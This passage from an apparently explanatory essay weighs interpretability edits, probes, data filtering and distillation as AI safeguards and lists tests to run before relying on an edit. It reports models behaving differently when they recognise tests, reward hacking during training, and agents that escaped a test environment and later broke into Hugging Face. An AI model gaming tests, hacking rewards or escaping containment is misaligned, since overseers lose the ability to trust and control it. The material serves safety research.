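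Inhibiting these representations affected deception slightly more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but the effect was still modest. The experiment used directions calculated by contrasting sets of prompts, so it is more evidence about editing activations in general than about SAEs.

An audit can succeed with a much weaker edit than a safeguard needs. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* calls a set of features a "causal handle" if changing it changes the behaviour, and a "complete intervention bottleneck" only if no permitted change to the model's activity can bring the behaviour back while the clamp is on. An audit needs only a causal handle, because the auditors choose the prompts and run the model themselves, nobody is searching for a way around the edit, and no customer receives the damaged answers.

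An edit that fails three times out of four would be useless as a safeguard, but it can still be informative in testing. Suppose a model recognises every test, and misbehaves in 1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 9% when it doesn't. If the edit hides the test from the model in a quarter of runs, the misbehaviour rate rises from 1% to 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 9% = 3%, which is a clear warning.

If misbehaviour doesn't rise, the result is much weaker evidence, because the model may be well behaved or the edit may have left most of its awareness intact. A rise can mislead too, because a strong edit may damage the model's judgement. Repeating the audit with random directions of the same length would help rule out such damage as the cause.

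The problem has grown since these tests began. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested far more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. A critique of a related card, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates this awareness and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* acknowledges that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not justify confidence about how it behaves in the real world.

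### What companies do in products

Developers mostly read activations in deployed systems without changing them. The interpretability company Goodfire once offered a demo and a programming interface for steering Llama 3 with SAE features, but its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* marks both as deprecated. Goodfire's more recent *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to detect when a model cheats to earn reward during training. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's main task is to monitor and debug training runs by analysing the models' internals.

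Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring also starts with probes on activations. Other models then review the monitored model's reasoning and actions, and people decide whether to intervene. When OpenAI replayed the activity of agents that had escaped a test environment and later broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

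Using a feature to trigger an alarm has practical advantages over clamping it. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, whereas a clamp triggered by mistake gives a user a bad answer without warning. Reviewers can also check each alert against the transcript and use the record of past alerts to see how often the detector is wrong.

### The dispute over SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team raised doubts about SAEs for this kind of work in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. Probes limited to only a few SAE features did noticeably worse on those unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team then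 gave SAE research a lower priority, though it still considered SAEs useful for exploring what a model represents.

This experiment tested detection, so it is more relevant to the gate in conditional clamping than to the clamp. But most of the improvement in Guardrails came from the gate, and a safeguard has to work on requests its designers didn't foresee. The blog Astral Codex Ten similarly reports that, during this period, different teams got different features from the same model, features that had looked precise turned out to be vague, and attempts at useful work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

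SAE researchers have responded to the negative results in two ways. Some argue that earlier studies used SAEs badly, and Arad and colleagues' results on choosing features by their effect on the output support this view. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) instead accept the negative results for concepts that researchers can specify in advance, but defend SAEs as a way to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

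If they are right, the reply supports using sparse features for audits more than for safeguards. An auditor might not have looked for a feature for "fake or suspicious content" that grows during training. Hazardous biology, by contrast, is a known concept with plenty of example texts, so a developer can train a probe for it directly.

### Switching off neurons instead

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata makes a more radical challenge. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, turns out to respond to V shapes. In his account, most of the remaining cases arise when a neuron's meaning expands to related things during training. For example, one neuron that detected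 the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole appears to be the positive or negative side of a neuron, counted separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

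Some people at OpenAI called the essay's finding a historic moment, but interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, said it was not a significant update to the big picture and that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The size of the advance is also hard to judge. Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but that was in GPT-2 XL with older tools, so thezvi cautions against comparing 1.7% directly with 90%. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL again, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

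If Cammarata is right, suppression could become simpler, because developers could edit neurons directly and write the change into the weights. They would not have to train an SAE or deal with its reconstruction error. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* raises the possibility of developers deactivating the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceiving, but warns that Cammarata may be wrong.

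Readable neurons would not make suppression complete, though. Cammarata's example of a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so switching it off could also affect those subjects. He expects deception to consist of smaller building blocks that researchers will have to find by looking. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also objects that even if researchers understand some of what each neuron does, a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, because neurons may do something quite different in combination. A developer would still have to show that no other set of neurons can produce the behaviour.

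### Filtering and distillation

Removal methods try to produce weights that never held the knowledge. The most direct method is to filter hazardous text out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the unlearning methods tested for comparison could resist.

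This is much stronger evidence of removal than any SAE-based edit has produced, and it applies even when the weights are public. But filtering has to happen before training, so it can't repair an existing model. The filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a web search. A hosted service with search would therefore need another safeguard. A clamp could be one, because it acts on whatever text the model is reading.

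In distillation, developers suppress the unwanted ability in an existing model, then train a fresh network to imitate that model's outputs on ordinary text. Anything that remains in the old weights but never shows in those outputs should mostly not transfer. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests this, along with a version that uses less compute by starting from a copy of the suppressed model with noise added to its weights. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the noised version resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

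Distillation could come closer than clamping to removing hazardous knowledge. A new network trained to imitate the clamped model would contain neither the clamp nor the original weights. None of the clamping studies discussed here has tried this. The new network would still learn hazardous knowledge wherever the clamp failed to switch on, and it would learn any confident wrong answers the clamp produced. Distillation would also take far more compute than clamping, which is attractive largely because it requires no retraining.

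### Tests to pass before relying on an edit

The right tests depend on who has access to the model. Every deployment should pass the first four tests below. It should also pass the last three if customers can train the model or anyone can download its weights.

1. **Nearby harmless knowledge.** Test the edited model on college biology and medicine, with open-ended questions as well as multiple choice. Scores on history and geography can't reveal the most likely damage.
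2. **Varied requests.** Reword the hazardous questions in plain language, translate them, bury them in long documents, and ask for the same knowledge through different tasks. Record whether the selected features fire each time. If none of 3,000 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate for requests of that kind is probably below 0.1% (by the usual 95% standard), but a determined attacker will look for other kinds.
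3. **Real traffic.** Measure how often the clamp switches on for ordinary users, and what their answers look like when it does.
4. **A simpler rival.** Compare the clamp with a linear probe that triggers a refusal, with both set to disrupt the same number of harmless requests. If the probe stops as many hazardous ones, the clamp adds only complexity.
5. **Harmless fine-tuning.** Train the model on several ordinary tasks and repeat the first two tests. A provider should do this for each new customer model before serving it.
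6. **Relearning on held-out facts.** Fine-tune on some of the suppressed facts and test on others, alongside a model that never learned the subject. For a hosted model, keep the clamp on throughout.
7. **Recovery inside the model.** Search for changes to the activations that restore the answers, fit them on some questions and test them on others, and run the same search towards wrong answers. Anyone who holds the weights can make such changes, so an edit that fails here should not be the reason for publishing them.
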